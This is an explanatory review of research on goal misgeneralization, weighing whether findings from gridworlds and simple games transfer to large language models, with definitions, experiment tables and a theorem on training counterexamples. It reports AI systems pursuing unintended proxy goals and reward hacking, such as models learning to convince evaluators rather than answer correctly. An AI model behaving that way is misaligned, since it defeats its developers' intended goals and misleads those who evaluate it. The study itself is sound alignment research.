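# When toy-environment findings on goal misgeneralization transfer to large models

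## Goal misgeneralization, toy environments and the question of transfer

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct. People have publicly discussed this worry since at least 2016, and researchers published the first experiments that deliberately produced the failure in 2022. The clearest of these experiments use toy environments, which are gridworlds (small maps of square cells) and simple video games in which researchers train an agent from scratch. The worry mostly concerns much larger systems, especially large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots and software agents.

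A short box in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, explains how such systems can become misaligned, that is, acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. Its example of goal misgeneralization comes from a toy environment, where researchers trained a game agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, relies more heavily on this experiment and similar ones, citing them as "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence".

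The coin agent is enough to show that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, since that takes only one case. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence is not yet enough to settle how today's AI behaviour would scale up to a loss of human control. To conclude from the game that a language model is likely to fail this way, or that a remedy which worked in the game will work in the model, we need the further premise that whatever produced the result in the game is also at work in the model. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Goal Misgeneralization* that they built many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice.

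### Policies, rewards and shifts

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. After it acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that takes in what the system observes and outputs its next action. For example, a game agent observes pixels and outputs moves, while a language model observes the text so far and outputs the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

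A trained policy doesn't necessarily contain a copy of the reward that shaped it. Training selects a rule that scored well in the training situations, and often many other rules would have scored about equally well. In the coin game, "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" produced the same moves as long as the coin was at the end. Going to the coin is the intended goal, while going to the end is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns almost the same reward in training but leads to different behavior in other situations.

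An agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level behave differently only under a distribution shift, a change between the situations seen in training and those encountered later. Moving the coin is a very mild shift because the obstacles and controls stay the same. If researchers add a level with a moved coin to the training set, it becomes a distinguishing example. An agent that heads for the end of that level loses reward, so training can discourage that behavior.

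### Two definitions

The coin experiment comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who also gave the first formal definition. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like the running of a fixed program. To make the second condition precise they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did:

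$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

The first sum runs over candidate goals, each written as a reward function $R$. Each term is the probability of the trajectory given an agent pursuing $R$, weighted by the goal's prior plausibility $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$. The second sum does the same for "devices" $d$, which are rules that map observations to actions without pursuing a goal. The condition is that $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over the policy's trajectories. Bayes' rule then indicates the likely goal by giving each $R$ a posterior weight proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$.

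Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 gridworld, where the candidate goals are the squares. They scripted the trajectories by hand instead of taking them from a trained network. For paths that ran straight to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from an agent. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route, it gave 0.07. So the test separates the two cases when the possible goals can be listed. They admit that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For a language model, the inequality is a way of thinking about the problem, but computing it is unrealistic.

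Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without the probabilities, and their definition covers any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Tuning can mean a better prompt or further training on a small amount of data. They call this definition of capability provisional. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if, without tuning, it can be viewed as doing the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

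The main difference between the definitions is the requirement that the model *could* have achieved the intended goal, and this may decide how the coin agent is classified. Langosco and colleagues mention that such an agent might not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar position. If so, it still meets their definition, because it runs the level with skill and scores badly. Under the other definition, if brief tuning would not get the agent to fetch the coin, the case counts as a lack of capability. The distinction matters for transfer because failure to see a coin may be a quirk of one small vision network. A robust tendency to pursue the wrong target, in a system that sees the coin perfectly well, is more worrying and would more plausibly carry over.

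Both definitions are also based on behaviour. Shah and colleagues explicitly state that a model can meet theirs without an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one. The coin agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to show "spontaneous goal emergence" under either definition.

Neither definition puts a number on bad performance either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer one possible yardstick in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They call performance detrimental only if it falls below the baseline value, which is the value attained when nobody deploys the agent. The coin agent that runs past its coin earns zero, the same as an agent left switched off. Shah and colleagues studied a second agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world. In training, it had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner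 that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, which it would have avoided by standing still. Measured by the training reward, only the sphere agent's performance was detrimental.

### Loss of competence and reward hacking

When Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a capability failure, since the policy no longer worked and the agent pursued no apparent goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents.

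Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the system scores highly on a reward that was itself wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The reward tracked the evaluators' approval, which was a flawed proxy for correctness. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by applying the training reward to the unwanted behaviour, which scores well if the system is reward hacking and badly if its goal has misgeneralized.

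That check is trivial in a game, where the reward is a line of code, but it can be impossible with a language model. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so it learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers. But the people who rated answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness first. They may have rewarded this kind of answer, in which case the behavior isn't an example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues could not settle the question even after asking one of InstructGPT's authors.

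The labels in the literature are unreliable either way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, so the resulting habit of choosing A is goal misgeneralization, as they say. They still use "reward hacking" in the title, and they note that researchers working on language models use the phrase for the broader family. Readers of such papers therefore have to check whether the reward was correct.

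### Two ways of training

The coin agent starts as a neural network with no prior training. It takes the game's pixels as input, receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else, and plays 200 million time steps across 100,000 automatically generated levels. It learns through PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and one run takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The network learns everything it can do, from jumping over obstacles to heading for the end of the level, in one game with a single reward.

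More recent toy work follows this pattern on purpose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train maze agents with 4.8 million parameters to reach an object of a given shape and colour, for 3 million steps per stage. Some mazes also contain a distractor object that doesn't affect the reward, and many agents go through a second stage with a different target object. Values that an agent picked up in the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young call the setting a deliberately controlled toy and list its limits: one architecture, one algorithm, one kind of task, at most two stages and a single random seed per agent.

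A large language model has a much longer training history. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers first pre-train a network on an enormous body of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage the model learns patterns in the data and is not rewarded for reaching a goal. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples to adapt it to particular uses. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from human preferences or from automatic checks of mathematics and code.

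The six open models of *K2-Horizon* (2026) are a current, publicly documented example. Their pre-training data is heavy in web text and includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The training data includes records of AI agents at work well before the final stages. For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. They then merged the experts' parameters into one model and fine-tuned the result. It is hard to say what the training reward of such a model is, whereas the coin agent had a single reward that is easy to state.

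### From a measured effect to another system

Toy environments make it cheap to change one ingredient and train again, which is how one learns what causes what. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, set out the vocabulary for this. A *training recipe*, written $\psi$, is everything controllable that produces a model: architecture, data, optimizer, reward, stages of training. An intervention $a$ changes some part of the recipe, and $y$ is the outcome of interest. The causal effect of the intervention is the difference it makes on average:

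$$\text{effect}(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a)\mid\psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\emptyset)\mid\psi\,],$$

where $y(a)$ is the outcome with the change and $y(\emptyset)$ the outcome without it. In the coin game, $a$ might be scattering the coin in a few training levels, and $y$ the share of test levels in which the agent runs past the coin to the end.

An experiment has internal validity if the intervention caused the measured difference. Toy experiments can have high internal validity because the researcher controls the whole recipe and can repeat the run. External validity is whether an effect measured in one setting, the *source*, also holds in the setting one cares about, the *target*. The formula includes the recipe $\psi$ because the effect may differ under a different recipe.

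Developers routinely test ideas on small models before committing to a large one, with mixed results. König and colleagues point to a 67-billion-parameter model whose performance its developers predicted accurately from runs with a thousandth of the compute. They also collect cases where prediction failed, especially across different recipes, and argue that establishing that a result holds at scale requires running the larger experiment. Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that conclusions from small runs about which training data is better can flip after minor changes to the training settings. These findings all concern small models that share most of their recipe with the large one, whereas the coin agent differs from a large language model in architecture, data and stages of training.

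There is still a general argument for transfer, which Langosco and colleagues make. They name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization: training diverse enough to produce robust abilities, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost every real task of any complexity meets both. If these preconditions were sufficient, the failure should appear in nearly all such tasks, in language models as much as in games.

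But the preconditions are necessary, not sufficient, as the same researchers stress. They write that whether a system learns the proxy depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which lead a learner to settle on one rule when several fit its data equally well. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not predict which goal training will produce, only that both are possible. Because these biases depend on the model and how it is trained, they may not carry over from toy environments. A small vision network trained from random initialization may learn "go right" more easily than "find the coin", but it does not follow that a network already trained on trillions of tokens of text would do the same.

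## What the toy experiments found

The first two papers on goal misgeneralization report seven experiments in which a game-playing agent showed this failure. Langosco and colleagues ran the first four in the table below, and Shah and colleagues ran the other three. The experiments differ mainly in the kind of proxy goal the agent learned.

| Experiment | In training | At test | Kind of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
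| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Direction |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Location |
| Maze with a yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | Red line and yellow gem | Visual feature |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Means to the goal |
| Monster Gridworld | Episodes of 25 steps | Episodes of 200 steps | Means to the goal |
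| Tree Gridworld | Trees plentiful | Trees scarce, because the agent felled them | Means to the goal |
| Cultural transmission | Partner takes the right route | Partner takes a wrong route | Imitation |

The proxies in the last column are the researchers' interpretations. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, but say that showing a plausible proxy exists is enough for their purposes. Applying a result to another system requires more than a plausible proxy, because a different proxy would lead to a different prediction.

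### Direction: the coin game

In CoinRun, the coin game described earlier, the agent ran past a moved coin to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's proxy goal as "move right".

The coin in training was always beside a tall wall, so the agent may have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right. An agent that sought the wall should have stopped there or come back. But the space beyond the wall was new to the agent, so its behaviour there is weaker evidence about what it had learned in ordinary levels.

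The permeable wall also showed that two parts of the agent had learned different things. PPO, the training algorithm, trains one network to produce both a policy, which picks the moves, and a value estimate, or critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses these predictions to adjust the policy, but the policy doesn't use them during play. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, yet the policy carried on through. The same reward in the same levels had thus taught the critic to value a location and the policy to move in a direction. A researcher who inspected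 only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The evidence is less clear on how completely the agent ignores the coin. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss it. Their own agent missed it less often, so the coin may have had some weak influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin had practically no influence on it.

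We also don't know whether the agent recognizes a coin in an unusual place, which matters under the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same project, investigated this by examining features inside a network. One feature appeared to detect coins in ordinary levels, but in levels with moved coins, no feature seemed to detect them independently of their surroundings. The paper describes these results as somewhat inconclusive.

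They also tested another team's published CoinRun model, and it ran past the coin in the same way. Jacob Hilton, who led the work that had analysed that model, pointed out in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post that it had trained on a slightly different version of the game. The test had therefore changed more than the coin's position. Hilton still had "no doubt" that getting to the end of the level was the best description of the agent's goal.

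### Location: the cheese in the corner

The maze agent, drawn as a mouse, received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a close relative of this agent in much more detail. Langosco and colleagues had trained that related agent with the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 block of squares in the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese lay outside the block and the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs.

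The agent's choices were fairly predictable. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using just three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to fetch the cheese when it was farther from the corner or from the fork where the paths split. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, which is odd because the agent has to walk around walls. They conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. In some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

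Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and, about halfway through, found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the cheese's position. A channel is a grid of numbers that the network computes from the image. They replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a large value often sent the agent to another part of the maze.

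This agent detects the cheese and can navigate to it, so a failure of perception is unlikely to explain why it sometimes goes to the corner instead. That makes it a clearer case under the stricter definition than the coin agent. But the agent usually fetches the cheese, so "it wants to reach the corner" is a poor summary of its behavior. Mini and colleagues describe it as having several goals that depend on context.

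This description may not fit the agent in the original demonstration, which was trained with the cheese in one fixed spot. Mini and colleagues found that networks trained with the cheese in the single corner square or a 2-by-2 block did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. A fairly small difference in training, within one game and one architecture, changed the kind of failure.

### Visual feature: the yellow line and the yellow gem

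In the other maze experiment, the researchers removed position as a cue. They trained the agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The agent seemed to have learned to look for a colour rather than a shape.

Neither object is a yellow line, so the training reward does not determine which choice is right. Langosco and colleagues therefore say the behaviour is goal misgeneralization if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The experiment is better evidence about which feature training favours than about how often agents go wrong.

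The test needs careful interpretation even as evidence about features. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran it with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems about 20% of the time. An agent might therefore go to the gem because it can't see the line. They redrew the objects, fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed the dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained after these changes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

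Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive images, which is a simpler explanation than a switch from following colour to following shape. Each image is given to the agent as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent that happened to learn to find the yellow line through the green grid will therefore also find a green line, but not a red one.

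If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also tend to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). This was a weaker relationship than the researchers expected, so something besides the choice of grid probably affected the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape after all.

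Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, again with only the seed changed, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across multiple seeds in their experiments, but an exception this rare could easily not appear in a handful of runs.

In another maze experiment, Brown and Young offered agents pairs of objects with various shapes and colours. Unlike in the earlier experiment, shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black had the weakest. Brown and Young note that this agrees with earlier work on image networks. Both teams trained convolutional networks with PPO in generated mazes, but they used different objects, colours and image sizes. The finding that agents generalize by colour therefore didn't hold even across two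 maze experiments, and it would be rash to expect it to hold for a much less similar system.

### Means to the goal: keys, shields and trees

In the experiments so far, the proxy happened to accompany the reward. A proxy can also help the agent get the reward. For example, collecting keys is useful to an agent that has to open chests, and the worry is that training will produce an agent that keeps collecting keys when more are no longer useful.

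**Keys and Chests** tests goal misgeneralization in a maze. The agent picks up any key it touches, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and receives a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless to it. This delay lowered its return, because later rewards count for slightly less. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is already carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

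Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which is much less tidy than "move right". A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post wondered whether the goal might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The two goals would look alike in many mazes, but an agent with the second would eventually get every reward, just more slowly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same game to test a remedy, also finds the proxy difficult to define, so it reports the average number of keys in the agent's inventory. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably put too much weight on collecting them.

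**Monster Gridworld** has the same structure, but the distribution shift comes only from letting the agent play longer. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns +1 and a collision with a monster earns −1, unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no reward themselves. During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so the agent should collect shields. Later the monsters are often all gone, and the agent should collect apples instead.

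Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and others on 200-step episodes, then ran all of them for 200 steps. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples. Their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields, and they collected somewhat more apples once the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

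Shah and colleagues stress that the short episodes did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agents ate some apples and were rewarded for it, but they were never rewarded for picking up a shield. However, an agent that overvalued shields lost little reward in the first 25 steps, so training did little to discourage it.

**Tree Gridworld** has no separate test phase. The agent learns continuously on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and earns +1 for each tree it chops down. If $n$ trees are left, a new one appears at each step with probability

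$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(11)}\right).$$

This comes to about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. To earn the most in the long run, the agent has to leave trees standing when they are scarce.

At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. As it improved, it felled nearly every tree in most copies of the world and then got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and later to chop freely only when seven or more were standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the trees never came back and the agent never recovered. Chopping fast led to a high long-run reward as long as trees were plentiful, but the agent became good enough at it to make them scarce.

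This could be ordinary inexperience rather than goal misgeneralization, since the agent had never encountered scarce trees and learned what to do once it had. Which it is depends on whether the agent, when it cut down the trees, needed only a little tuning to chop sustainably. Its slow recovery seems to suggest that it needed more, but it is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because an agent in a world without trees has very little reward to learn from. Either way, the experiment shows that an agent can cause its own distribution shift, and that continued learning may come too late to prevent the damage.

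The result also has less independent support than the coin game result. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a student project, confirmed with the original researchers that they had not released code for the gridworld. It rebuilt the game from the published description and got an agent training in it, but had not yet replicated the failure.

### Imitation: following a misleading partner

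In the cultural transmission experiment, the sphere agent described earlier trained with a partner that knew the route but disappeared at random during an episode. The agent therefore learned to follow the partner and remember the order of the spheres. At test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout and tried different kinds of partner. When the partner always went to a wrong sphere, the agent did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

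The agent's observations included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information to detect the problem. A sensible strategy would be to follow the partner, notice the penalty, and start exploring. Shah and colleagues say that the agent could, in principle, easily realize it was visiting the wrong places. But the partner was always right during training, so the agent never had a chance to learn that penalties can mean the partner is unreliable. The failure can be read as a missing ability to judge partners, as well as a goal of following them.

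Besides the reward for visiting spheres, training included an auxiliary objective that pushed the network to predict the partner's position. This objective did not reward the agent for following, but it did make the partner's position prominent in what the network learned. That may have made imitation an easier rule to learn than it would have been with the reward alone. Testing this would require training the agent again without the auxiliary objective.

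### The check on the formal definition

Langosco and colleagues' remaining experiment is the gridworld check described earlier, which used scripted paths instead of trained agents. The full results cover four kinds of path. The two middle columns show how well the agent and device explanations fit, with smaller numbers meaning a better fit.

| Path | $-\log p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ | Probability of an agent |
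|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The paths to the right goal and to the wrong goal get the same probability. This is correct because the calculation is only meant to detect goal-directed behaviour. The low reward then shows that the goal is the wrong one.

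The comparison is easier than it looks, however, because a device in this experiment reacts only to the type of square directly in front of it, such as an empty square or a wall. It has no access to its own position, so it will do badly at explaining a straight path across the grid. A trained network is a far more flexible rule, so we can't infer from the check that the coin agent or the maze agent would pass against a stronger rival.

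### How the researchers chose their cases

All seven experiments with trained agents produced the failure the researchers were looking for. To judge how common the failure is, we would also need to know how many attempts ended differently. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display the failure, and they list the criteria an example had to meet. The agent had to behave well in training and badly at test, visibly keep its skills, and do almost perfectly on some non-trivial task that could be called its goal. Agents that failed without pursuing such a task coherently did not qualify.

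When a reader asked how much the examples had to be adjusted to produce the failures, Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, answered from memory. The partner-following example needed no adjustment, because the team found the failure in an agent built for another purpose. Monster Gridworld needed quite a bit. The team wanted from the start an agent that overvalued shields, but at first the agent ran away from the monsters and had no use for shields. They fixed this by making the monsters faster. In another version the agent never learned to plan a path properly, perhaps because the apples and shields were too close together.

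Tree Gridworld was originally meant to be a version of the monster game with continuous learning. The team couldn't find an algorithm that learned it, and often the agent didn't even learn to collect shields. They eventually removed the shields, and the simpler game worked after some adjustment. Shah also mentioned many ideas that were never good enough to include in the paper. In one, a language model that summarized articles sometimes made up facts, but overall this looked like strange behaviour rather than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

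Another reader took this to mean that misgeneralization that leaves so much competence intact happens in weird circumstances and isn't the default. Shah agreed that this was true of systems at the time, but said he did not expect it to remain true as systems became more general and competent. The toy experiments don't test that forecast.

The design of an example matters less if someone predicted the outcome in advance. Matthew Barnett described Keys and Chests in 2019, including the reversed ratio of keys to chests at test, before Langosco and colleagues built it. He hoped to see an agent that gathered keys and earned no reward. The trained agent did collect too many keys, but it also opened chests, so Barnett predicted the direction of the effect correctly but overestimated its size.

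CoinRun is somewhere between a designed and a found case. According to jbkjr and Langosco, the agent trained on the ordinary game, in which the coin is always at the end, so the researchers only had to design the test. In the maze they did the reverse, moving the cheese to a fixed corner for training and using the ordinary game as the test. CoinRun is therefore better evidence than the maze that proxies arise in environments nobody built to produce them, and the outside team's model strengthens this point. But it is still one game, and the researchers picked it because they suspected that the coin's fixed position would cause trouble.

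Shah and colleagues ask for systematic work, such as varying at test each feature that stayed fixed during training and counting how often the goal misgeneralizes. Brown and Young's method comes closest to this. They trained an agent on each of 12 combinations of shape and colour, rather than picking out striking cases, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

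The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object of a pair the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time for pairs not used to fit the scores. The training reward did not require this consistency, since the agents had seen only one object at a time during training. This is better evidence than any single demonstration that small agents carry something like stable preferences into new situations. But it does not provide the missing failure rate. If an agent trained on red crosses faces a black cross and a red ring, the training reward does not make either choice a mistake.

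## How many training counterexamples remove a proxy goal

Most of the agents described so far never trained on a level where pursuing their proxy goal reduced their reward. Researchers have also added these counterexamples in controlled amounts and recorded how often the agents still failed. The results are the closest toy experiments come to a quantitative law of goal misgeneralization.

### The measured thresholds

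Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past it at test, and larger shares reduced this further. They didn't test shares between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might also work in this game.

In the maze experiment, the cheese could appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner, and each new agent trained with a larger region. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. When the region is five squares wide, the cheese is rarely in the exact corner, so nearly every level penalises "go to the corner square", but none penalises "go to the corner area and look for cheese there". A large share of counterexamples can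 therefore remove one proxy and leave a similar one in place, which makes the agents' continued use of location less surprising.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides the most systematic measurements. It built three gridworlds modelled on the earlier games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. It tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

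| Gridworld | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy goal. The threshold differs tenfold between games that have the same grid size and training algorithm and nearly the same network.

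The absolute number of counterexamples needed to remove a proxy goal varies, as the share does. In Cheese in the Corner, each update used a batch of 256 levels, and training ran for roughly 6,100 updates. With a 1% share, an agent met about 15,000 levels with the cheese in a random place, and it still tended to go to the corner at test. If the CoinRun agents had the usual 100,000 training levels, 2% was only about 2,000 levels with a moved coin, though each could come up many times.

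### When a proxy policy is good enough

The same paper offers a theory of why rare counterexamples can fail, based on two types of level. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return (total discounted reward) that policy $\pi$ earns on level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for $R$. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns more than $C$ below the maximum return under $R$. A fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

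Ordinary training aims to maximize average return over the training levels. No real training run reaches the maximum exactly, so the theory assumes only that training finds a policy whose average return is within a small amount $\varepsilon$, the optimization slack, of the best possible. Returns range from 0 to 1.

Theorem 1 shows that when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training and still pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return under the intended goal.

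The proof is short. Take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and does badly on every distinguishing level. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. If it loses $L$ on an average distinguishing level, its total shortfall in training is

$$\max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\rm Train}) - V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\rm Train}) = \alpha L,$$

where $\Lambda^{\rm Train}$ is the distribution of training levels. Since $L$ can't exceed 1, the shortfall is at most $\alpha$, and so at most $\varepsilon$. In deployment the same policy loses more than $C$ on a fraction $\beta$ of the levels.

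Suppose a proxy policy loses 0.8 of the return on each distinguishing level, and training may stop once the average loss in return is within a slack of $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the average loss is $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$, so training may stop at the proxy policy. At 10%, the average loss is 0.08, which exceeds the slack, so further training will find a better policy. The average loss equals the slack when $0.02/0.8 = 2.5\%$ of the training levels are distinguishing.

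Raising the share of counterexamples past break-even doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the intended goal. A policy might follow the proxy in only a fifth of the distinguishing levels and behave as intended in the rest. If those levels make up 10% of training, it loses an average of $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.016$, which is too little for training to remove it. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied behaved somewhat like this, since it usually fetched the cheese but sometimes went to the corner. Adding counterexamples may turn a consistent failure into an occasional one, which is harder to find in testing.

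### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 shows only that a bad outcome is possible. A policy that pursues the intended goal is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and the theorem does not favour either policy. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, which the paper explicitly does not model. The slack $\varepsilon$ is hard to know before training, so in practice the theorem can be used to explain a threshold but not to predict it.

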